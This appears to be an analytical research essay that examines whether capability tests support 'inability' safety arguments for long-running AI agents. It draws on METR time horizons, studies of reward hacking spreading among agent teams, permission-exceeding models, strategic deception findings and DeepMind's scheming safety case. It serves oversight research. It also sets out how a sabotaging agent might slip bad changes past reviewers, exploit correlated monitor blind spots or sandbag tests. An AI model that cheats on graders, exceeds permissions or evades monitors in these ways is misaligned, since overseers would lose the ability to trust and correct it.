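These errors may matter less for the rate of growth. If every human time were twice too long, horizons of two and four hours would really be one and two hours, which is still one doubling. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from November, tested how far this defence goes by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable:

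- including the uncertainty in human times widened their margins of error by 14 per cent;
- counting failed human attempts, which METR discards, raised them by 28 to 47 per cent;
- a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between one person and another, moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

With an error of the last kind, a 12-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about five hours to about 28.

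Witkin had already argued that the errors differ between tasks. Experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case METR has overstated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, and true growth is slower. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the opposite bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release data on who attempted which tasks, which could help settle this.

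### Tidy tasks and real work

METR designs its tasks so that a program can score them, which excludes much of what people do at work. It also admits that in its tasks a single mistake rarely carries a penalty, other agents are never involved, and the environment usually doesn't change. When the first study ranked tasks by how closely they matched the messiness of real work, no model succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Those models are long out of date, but the gap in performance between tidy and messy tasks has not closed.

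METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who with Narayanan argues that AI is a normal technology, said he was not surprised. The same month, the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on work its own staff do, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). AI has helped with research despite such weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work, reportedly by a factor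 of about two.

The largest claimed gap comes from Naam (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform in the companies' own work. It compares these with a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success, extrapolated for the strongest models in September 2026. That horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

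That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The 26.7 hours comes from converting an index of many benchmarks into a time horizon, not from a measurement by METR. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also addresses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which could matter a great deal at 80 per cent success. If a quarter of the requests of every length were impossible, even a perfect AI would succeed only 75 per cent of the time and would have no 80 per cent horizon. But a quarter is a lot to assume, and even a much smaller gap than Naam's would be a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work.

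How much METR's results matter for oversight depends on what an AI system would have to do to undermine it. Making a change that passes a fixed set of automatic checks is a well-defined software problem, the kind of task on which METR's results show the fastest gains. Predicting what engineers will find odd when they review a change takes judgement, and one mistake may be enough to expose the attempt. METR's chart is therefore better evidence about AI systems' ability to pass automatic checks than about their ability to get past human reviewers. A company that relies only on automatic checks should be more worried by the trend than one whose engineers read the changes carefully.

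### How much autonomy people grant

METR's tests measure the autonomy a model is capable of. Learning how much autonomy people actually give it requires looking at how they use it. A company can approve every action of an agent with a week-long time horizon, or let a much weaker agent work all night unsupervised.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) measured the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was fairly smooth and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that people were giving agents longer jobs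 for reasons besides better models, such as growing trust.

Those 45 minutes are the agent's working time, while the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, is based on how long tasks take a person, so the two cannot be compared directly. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, 45 minutes of its time covers nearly four hours of human work. The typical turn of under a minute is still far below what the model could do, but the longest turns may have been close to it.

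Anthropic also found that new users let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This can be a sensible way to supervise, and is probably better than clicking "approve" hundreds of times without reading, but it works only while the person is watching and can recognise trouble before the agent has finished.

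The study estimated that, among agents other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73 per cent of actions had a person involved in some way and only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. These figures are fairly reassuring, but they cover one developer's customers and date from most of a year before METR reported time horizons of a working week.

There are signs that developers were supervising agents less closely even then. METR had been running an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, and its *Progress Report* explains why the method stopped working. Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain work, because they expected AI to speed that work up. Many were also running several agents at once, which made it hard to time any one task. A developer running five agents can give each of them, on average, at most a fifth of her attention.

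The autonomy people give models can also change much faster than the autonomy those models are capable of. New capabilities usually come with a new model, which gives developers a chance to test them. But a user can go from approving every action to approving none by changing one setting, without a new model or a new test.

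## What changes when an AI works longer on its own?

Suppose the software company now lets its overnight coding agent run from Monday evening until Friday, with a single review at the end. The model is the same one the company already tested, but a longer run can still weaken either premise of an inability argument for its safety. The route premise is that the harm requires some ability, and how much ability a route requires depends on who is watching. The ability premise is that the model lacks that ability, and test results support this only if the tests resembled the job.

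### Fewer checks and more attempts

When the engineers reviewed the work every morning, a bad change made on Monday night had to pass their review on Tuesday. If they don't review it until Friday, it can cost customers money for three days before they see it. The agent wouldn't need to be good at hiding the change, so the route premise fails for much the same reason as when both engineers were off sick.

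The alarm program still runs all week, but Manheim and Homewood explain why automatic controls cannot simply replace people. Control requires either someone judging events as they happen or limits set in advance. Such limits are enough on their own only if the designers have worked out every relevant situation, as engineers do for fuel injector pumps. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a week of changes to a billing system.

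Long runs also give an agent more attempts, which weakens the ability premise. METR runs an AI six times on each task. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average would fail all six runs 94 per cent of the time, and would look incapable. If it made a hundred independent attempts during the week, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Real attempts are less independent than the calculation assumes. In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail, and where an agent always fails, a hundred attempts are no better than one. But METR's six runs all start from scratch, while an agent in the middle of a long job can see what went wrong in its last attempt. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), noted that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes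 instead of repeating failed actions. Retrying could therefore help an agent more or less than the calculation suggests, and six fresh runs can't show which.

An agent that runs out of legitimate approaches may also turn to forbidden ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement in propensity, but it does not show that Astra, the more capable model, is unable to exceed its permissions.

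### What builds up during a long run

Permissions tend to accumulate because a missing one stops the work, while an unnecessary one causes no visible trouble. If the agent needs the payroll records to fix a bug, an engineer may grant access and forget to withdraw it. The agent can then tamper with payroll using access it already has, whereas before it would have had to break in. This weakens the route premise, although nobody decided to take a bigger risk. The company could avoid this fairly easily by making each permission expire.

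Agents on long jobs also keep notes so that they can resume their work. By Thursday, the notes may describe how the billing system works, which checks are slow and which approaches have failed. An agent that starts a test without notes lacks this information, so its failure is weak evidence about what the same model could do on Thursday. This is a problem for the ability premise.

The amount of work to review also grows. At 300 changes a night, the agent would make about 1,200 by Friday morning. If each change takes two minutes to review, two engineers would need five hours each for one night's changes and 20 hours each for the whole batch. If they instead check 120 of the 1,200 at random, a single bad change has a 90 per cent chance of going unread, even if the agent cannot make it look innocent. This again weakens the route premise.

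Manheim and Homewood argue that overseers also need to understand a system's design, its parts and how they interact, so reading faster would not solve the problem. Engineers who wrote none of this week's code will understand less of it than they did of last week's. They may well let other AI agents review it.

### When agents can see each other's work

Developers usually test models one at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether reward hacking spreads in such teams. An agent reward hacks when it earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

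Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An honest agent could either hand in a correct solution that failed the test or point out that the test was wrong. Vaid used six commercial models, but about four-fifths of the agents were copies of one, GPT-5.6 Luna.

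When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

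Catching a cheat did not reliably keep other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in a record that other agents could read. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, nearly always marked "rejected", 59 went on to cheat.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so in this case, at least, little of the effect carried over through the notes.

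Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing was marked as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The cheating stopped on the next problem, when all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

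Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, particularly early on. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the record already listed it as "accepted". In the networks, the cheating rate was 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without them.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

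These experiments mostly measured propensity, and the agents cheated openly, in a record anyone could read. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task. The results still matter for the ability premise, because Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat spreads partly by looking like permission and partly by giving other agents a working method. If methods spread, a team can do whatever its most able member can do. Suppose one agent in a hundred would find a harmful method on its own. A single agent would probably fail the test, but there is about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) that at least one of 256 independent agents would find the method, and the others might then read about it.

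### Errors compound

Long runs are also difficult for the agent, because a plan to undermine oversight over several days contains many steps, and a mistake in any of them could ruin it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a person.

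An agent's success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and its 50 per cent time horizon, H, is its half-life. If it has a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25 per cent chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. In general it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/H). Setting this equal to a required success rate r and solving for t gives:

t = H × log₂(1/r)

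For 99 per cent reliability, log₂(1/0.99) is about 0.0145, so an agent with a 16-hour (960-minute) horizon is 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. The table also shows a 40-hour horizon, which is about what METR reported for the strongest models in November 2026.

| Required success rate | Longest task if H is 16 hours | Longest task if H is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 16 hours | 40 hours |
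| 80 per cent | 5 hours 9 minutes | 12 hours 53 minutes |
| 90 per cent | 2 hours 26 minutes | 6 hours 5 minutes |
| 99 per cent | 14 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99.9 per cent | 1.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

An agent that often fails at two-day tasks when it has nothing to hide seems unlikely to carry out a two-day deception without a slip. This is a serious reply to worries about long autonomy. Deception also leaves less room for mistakes than ordinary work does. A coding agent can run its tests, see an error and fix it, but it can't make an engineer forget something she has noticed.

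However, Ord's model does not fit the measurements very well. It predicts that an agent's 80 per cent horizon is 0.322 times its 50 per cent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. For GPT-5, which had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model predicts 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. More generally, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, while the model implies about three times, so agents do worse on short tasks than it predicts.

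In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption that the failure rate is constant. He accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added a second number, k, to let the rate change during a task. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/H)^k), where t is the length of the task and H is the length at which the chance of success is 50%. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

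If k is 0.6, the 14 minutes shrink to about 50 seconds, which seems to strengthen the reply further. But the agent would also do better on long tasks. At 64 hours, four times its horizon, it would succeed about 20 per cent of the time instead of 6. Anyone arguing that long runs are safe has to account for both figures.

The 50-second figure is hardly more reliable than the 14-minute one. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long, so Ord called 99 per cent horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them. Measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could make the result unreliable.

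It is unclear whether failure rates fall during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the overall failure rate seem to fall with length, even if the rate is constant within every task. Among short tasks, the hard ones account for most of the failures. Among long tasks, nearly all the hard ones have already failed, so the remaining successes come from the easy ones.

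Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate were constant within tasks, the task length at which an agent has even odds of succeeding four times in a row would be four times shorter than its usual horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Under the paper's model, this suggests that failure rates rise as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found accelerating failure in a study of business decisions. In one case, performance collapsed within 16 self-directed steps.

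Reading such data as a rate within a task assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested this assumption by giving two open models the same problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. An agent may therefore fail at parts of a plan when it has to do them together, even if it can do each one separately.

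So agents' errors do compound, but nobody can yet reliably calculate how fast. The reply will also weaken as horizons grow. In Ord's original model, once an agent reaches 50 per cent reliability on tasks of a given length, its horizon has to double about six more times for it to reach 99 per cent. Ord put that at about four years when horizons were doubling every seven months. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take less than two years.

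### Many small acts or one decisive act

An agent that acts against its overseers many times also gives them many chances to notice. If they notice each act with probability q, and the acts are independent, the chance that they notice at least one of n acts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Even if q is only 1 per cent, overseers would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one of 300 acts. Anthropic has relied on a version of this argument. But the chance falls to 10 per cent with 10 acts and 1 per cent with one act.

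How reassuring this is depends on how many acts the harm requires. Slowly diverting money from thousands of customers might take hundreds of changes, while deleting the database and its backups might take one or two. Single faulty changes have done enormous damage by accident. An agent's tendency to make errors in long plans also offers little protection against a short act, which leaves little time to make a mistake. Both replies therefore work much better against long campaigns than against single decisive acts. A company worried about single decisive acts needs a high chance of catching each one, or a rule that no agent may take such an action without a person's approval.

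Even in a long campaign, overseers may notice too late. If the damage is complete after 50 of the 300 acts, they have only a 39 per cent chance of noticing one by then. They must also recognise that what they noticed is a real problem. If an alarm wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent changes, and there are 300 such changes a night, it will give about three false alarms a night. Engineers who get used to dismissing these may also dismiss a correct one.

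The biggest weakness is the assumption that each change is detected or missed independently of the others. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the alarm is blind to the kind of change the agent is making, and that otherwise it notices each one with probability 2 per cent. The average chance of noticing a change is still 1 per cent. But the chance of noticing at least one of 300 changes is only about 50 per cent, because half the time the alarm can't notice any of them. In the extreme case, the alarm has a 1 per cent chance of catching every such change and a 99 per cent chance of catching none, so the agent is no more likely to be caught after 300 changes than after one.

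Software monitors are quite likely to share blind spots, since a program that misses something once will tend to miss it again. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more broadly that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on the same models. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might have the same gaps. But Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, even though it and the workers were all copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

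Dependence can also help the overseers. If one discovery leads them to review everything the agent has done, they may find the other 299 acts as well. But they still need that first discovery, so the company should find out which kinds of change its alarm misses altogether, as well as measuring its average detection rate.

### Do long-running agents fail coherently?

To undermine oversight over a long period, an AI agent has to keep pursuing the same aim as well as avoid mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the failures of AI models look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" of unrelated mistakes.

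They gave models the same problem many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An AI's error can be split into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. An agent whose code fails the same test on every attempt shows bias, while one whose code fails a different test each time shows variance. Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when none are.

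Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of these settings, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their answers or errors varied. Among attempts at the same problem, the longer ones were still clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about as accurate. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because difficult problems take longer and cause more mistakes.

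Larger models were not always more coherent. As models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging many answers to a question reduced the incoherence. An agent can rarely do this, because it can't take an action 30 times and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. Critics on the forum LessWrong thought this went too far. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by a user called RobertM, objected that incoherence is measured only as a ratio, so a model that rarely errs can score as highly incoherent if its few errors vary, even if it is very good at reaching its goals. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questioned the comparison of longer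 and shorter attempts. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible, so the pattern might come from the questions instead of the models.

In the discussion that followed, one of the researchers agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. Another rejected RobertM's criticism that the study assumed models would not be deceptive. He argued that a deceptive model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias.

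That is true only if the model acts against its developers often. Suppose a model does a job correctly 999 times and deliberately sabotages it once. If a sabotaged job scores 1 and a correct one 0, the average error is 0.001 and the squared bias is 0.001², or one millionth. Nearly all of the error is therefore variance, and the incoherence is 99.9 per cent. This measure barely distinguishes rare, deliberate sabotage from a random accident.

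The study is therefore modest evidence against long campaigns, which would require a consistent aim over many hours and perhaps across many copies of a model. It provides very little evidence about single acts. None of its tasks gave models a reason to deceive anyone, and a model that successfully concealed something would not have made an error on them. The models it tested are also old now.

If failures do vary more in long runs, testing also becomes harder. An agent that does something destructive in one run out of 200 has a 97 per cent chance of getting through six test runs without doing it. The company would need about 600 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once.

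Hägele and colleagues also make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing. They believe their own tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, but they worry that where one exists, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. Vaid's agents faced flawed grading during their work rather than in training, but they failed very consistently, with 94 per cent doing the same forbidden thing when they had a cheat that the grading would accept.

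## Can tests of stealth show that a model is incapable?

The clearest published inability argument comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, May 2025) argues that a model that fails its tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing aims its developers do not want). The paper applies this argument to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, as the company's own staff would use it. There, a scheming model might sabotage code, research or the decisions of people who ask it for advice.

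The argument has the same shape as the one in the first section, with two abilities instead of one:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.
3. So the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth here means the ability to get around basic oversight.

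Because harm would require both abilities, DeepMind only has to show that one is missing. Suppose testers are 80 per cent sure that a model lacks the stealth and 60 per cent sure that it lacks the awareness. If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance that the model had both would be 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent. But both probably depend on general reasoning ability, so a model that has one is more likely to have the other. The chance that it has both could then be as high as 20 per cent.

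### The tests and the scores

In each of the five stealth tests, the model has to achieve something it should not without raising suspicion. The tests measure skills such as concealing the model's actions, avoiding an automatic monitor, breaking rules over a long job without being penalised, and influencing a person's decision. DeepMind compared the model's performance with that of people.

The eleven situational awareness tests measure whether a model can reason about itself as an agent in a particular setting and act on its conclusions. Most require the model to recognise that something about its set-up is limiting it.

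Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do well enough on either set of tests to concern DeepMind. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model's technical report, concluded that versions up to June 2025 had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, including the one for deceptive alignment. It also reported that the model showed some ability in every area tested.

Google DeepMind has since run the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, November 2025). The same report elsewhere counts five stealth tests. The results were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, and in many cases Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

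Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the new model succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other awareness tests were uneven, and its stealth was about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. DeepMind concluded that the model remained below the alert threshold, which is set to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Google has since released the Gemini 4 models, so none of these scores describes its strongest systems today.

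Google DeepMind has also relied on the argument when other evidence was less reassuring. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind accepted that this might affect users in rare situations, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. That conclusion depends heavily on the model's lack of capability, because its good behaviour can't be relied on.

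### One bad change can be enough

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published a detailed examination of the case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total between them. They tried to show that the model was not safe, because developers who write their own safety cases tend to look for reasons to believe them.

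The route premise is that severe harm requires top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. The reviewers looked for severe harm that had happened without that much stealth, and gave two main examples:

- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more.
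- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital started using faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

In both cases, one bad change reached a system where it could do great damage, and the ordinary controls did not stop it, even though nobody had hidden anything.

How much this weakens the premise depends partly on what counts as severe. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which starts at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The CrowdStrike outage meets that definition, but the Knight Capital incident does not. In other work, DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and left the threshold for society to decide. The CrowdStrike outage might not qualify by that standard.

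Both examples were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about scheming. But if an honest mistake can get through every check, so could a deliberate change that looks like one. The model would have to know which mistake would be harmful and make it look ordinary. This takes some stealth, but probably much less than the best human saboteurs have.

The reviewers also mention Société Générale, arguably a better example because it involved intent. In 2008 the French bank lost billions of euros on unauthorised bets that one of its traders had concealed. The trader was fairly junior, so a person does not have to be among the stealthiest in the world to do that much damage to a closely regulated bank.

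These examples are strong evidence that severe harm can happen without top human-level stealth, but much weaker evidence about how often a clumsy or moderately stealthy model would succeed. Companies release enormous numbers of software updates, and very few end like CrowdStrike's, so ordinary controls must catch most dangerous changes or keep them from spreading.

If less stealth is enough, however, the ability premise also becomes harder to support. DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks even the ordinary skill needed to get one bad change past a busy reviewer, because showing that it is worse than the best people at concealment would no longer be sufficient.

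The awareness half of the premise has a similar problem. DeepMind presented it as expert consensus, but the reviewers found that the cited work supports a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The cited work does not establish that "basic" awareness is the right minimum. One of the two main sources, by Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that need no situational awareness, such as reward hacking.

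A model may also not need to work out its situation, because its instructions, stored notes or the results of earlier work can already contain the details, as the overnight agent's notes do.

### Comparing an AI with an employee

DeepMind's reason for requiring *top* human-level stealth is that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies. An AI under similar oversight would therefore need to be about as skilled as those employees to do the same.

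DeepMind's diagram of the case cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found neither in the paper. They found a short paragraph, which they regard as an intuitive analogy, and they identified three assumptions behind it:

- ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders;
- companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees;
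- AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

The incidents at CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and Société Générale cast doubt on the first assumption. The second seems doubtful for any company that bought its agents to save staff time. The two engineers review three hundred changes each morning. A human colleague would take far longer than one night to write that many, and the engineers could ask him about them in person.

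As for the third, an AI agent can work faster than a person and produce more than people can read. Many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. A model may also be superhuman at something narrow, such as finding software flaws, and do things its overseers cannot follow. Such a model might get past review without being stealthy in the human sense.

People are also imperfect overseers, partly because they trust automatic systems too readily. The reviewers point out that in DeepMind's own test of decision sabotage, models influenced people's decisions without being detected 35 to 56 per cent of the time. They also worry that companies use AI to write the monitors, logs and tests that they later use to oversee AI, so the oversight may not be independent of the systems it is meant to check.

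The reviewers credit DeepMind with having already named ten of the 20 defeaters they list in examining the argument's logic, including the speed of AI, its greater number of opportunities, its possible superhuman skills and the economic pressure to oversee it less. The reviewers and DeepMind disagree mainly about what follows from the defeaters. DeepMind considered them important but still expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated how much risk the defeaters leave nor explained why that risk is acceptable.

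I would not expect anyone to precisely quantify the risk that an AI has an unknown superhuman skill, but DeepMind could have measured how well its reviewers and monitors perform. People who reviewed the paper found no such measurements in it. Without that information, "default oversight" could mean anything from careful reading by two people to automatic approval by a manager.

So the case may not be an inability argument. Like the software company's answer to its customer, it depends on somebody watching, since a model needs stealth only when there are overseers to avoid. It is closer to a control argument with an unusually detailed test of the model's ability to defeat the controls. Such an argument is reasonable to make, but its conclusion applies only where the oversight is as good as DeepMind assumed.

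### What failing a test shows

The ability premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities. The reviewers judged the evidence by asking whether the test results would be more likely if the premise were true than if it were false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without dangerous stealth would fail the tests 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it would fail 20 per cent of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks dangerous stealth by 95/20, or 4.75, so someone who started at 50 per cent confidence would end at about 83 per cent. If the tests were so narrow that a dangerously stealthy model would fail them 60 per cent of the time, the same failure would raise confidence only to about 61 per cent.

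The reviewers did not publish figures like these, because they thought that the probabilities would be highly subjective and that the tests overlapped too much. They gave verdicts in words instead:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require. | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on them. | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth. | Weak |
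| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness. | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests. | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness. | Weak |

So the results are fairly good evidence about how the model performs on DeepMind's tests, but the safety case depends on what the model could do in real use, and the results are rather poor evidence about that.

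The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests, the ones on covering tracks and avoiding a monitor, meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. A model could do badly on the long rule-breaking test because it plans badly. The results on two other tests were, if anything, weak evidence against the claim. DeepMind had warned that its human comparison scores were few and noisy, and should be taken "with a pinch of salt".

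Nine of the eleven tests of awareness are variations on one theme, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. Suppose that a model has the awareness but fails any given kind of test 30 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. It would fail eleven unrelated tests about twice in a million times (0.3¹¹), but it would fail three about 3 per cent of the time (0.3³). Failing all eleven tests would therefore leave reasonable doubt about whether the model lacks awareness, even though the result would look conclusive if the tests were treated as unrelated.

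The awareness tests also measure only what the model does, so a model that understands its situation could still fail because it uses tools badly, gives up too soon or does not act on what it knows. DeepMind acknowledged that it had not ruled out sandbagging. Most of the tests last a single session, so they would not detect awareness that builds up over days.

Both sets of tests are also open to doubt because DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, while a company uses it together with tools, memory, permissions, monitors and people. The reviewers listed eleven such components and noted that the tests examine one. DeepMind did give Gemini 3 Pro some extra software to help it reason and plan, but the tests did not reproduce the combination that people would use.

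A model that fails every attempt at a test may still be capable of succeeding occasionally. DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each test. If a model fails all 50, and the attempts are independent, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 6 per cent, since 0.94⁵⁰ is roughly 0.05. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 failed attempts in a row. The reviewers note that engineers typically have to show a failure rate of around one in a billion for the most dangerous conventional systems. Lowering the limit that far would take about three billion failed attempts in a row, and the reviewers know of no method that can establish such a low rate by observing a system's behaviour alone.

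The comparison with aircraft or nuclear plants is a little harsh, because a claim about ability differs from a claim about an accident rate. A model that cannot do something will fail the three-billionth attempt for the same reason it failed the first. But we can rely on this only if we know why it fails. Evidence from inside the model, showing that it does not represent its situation or cannot plan the necessary steps, could tell us much more than another thousand failures would, but DeepMind's case contained no such evidence.

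### A case without an expiry date

DeepMind expected its case that Gemini models are incapable to hold for only about four months, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors. The reviewers consider this estimate too informal, because DeepMind did not say what measurable change would invalidate the case sooner.

The main concern is incentives. Customers want agents that understand where they are working, plan well and can predict what people will think, so developers deliberately train models in these skills. Each skill also makes a model better at stealth or situational awareness. A developer that argues its model is safe because it lacks these abilities is therefore working to make that argument false, and should be able to say when it expects the argument to stop holding.

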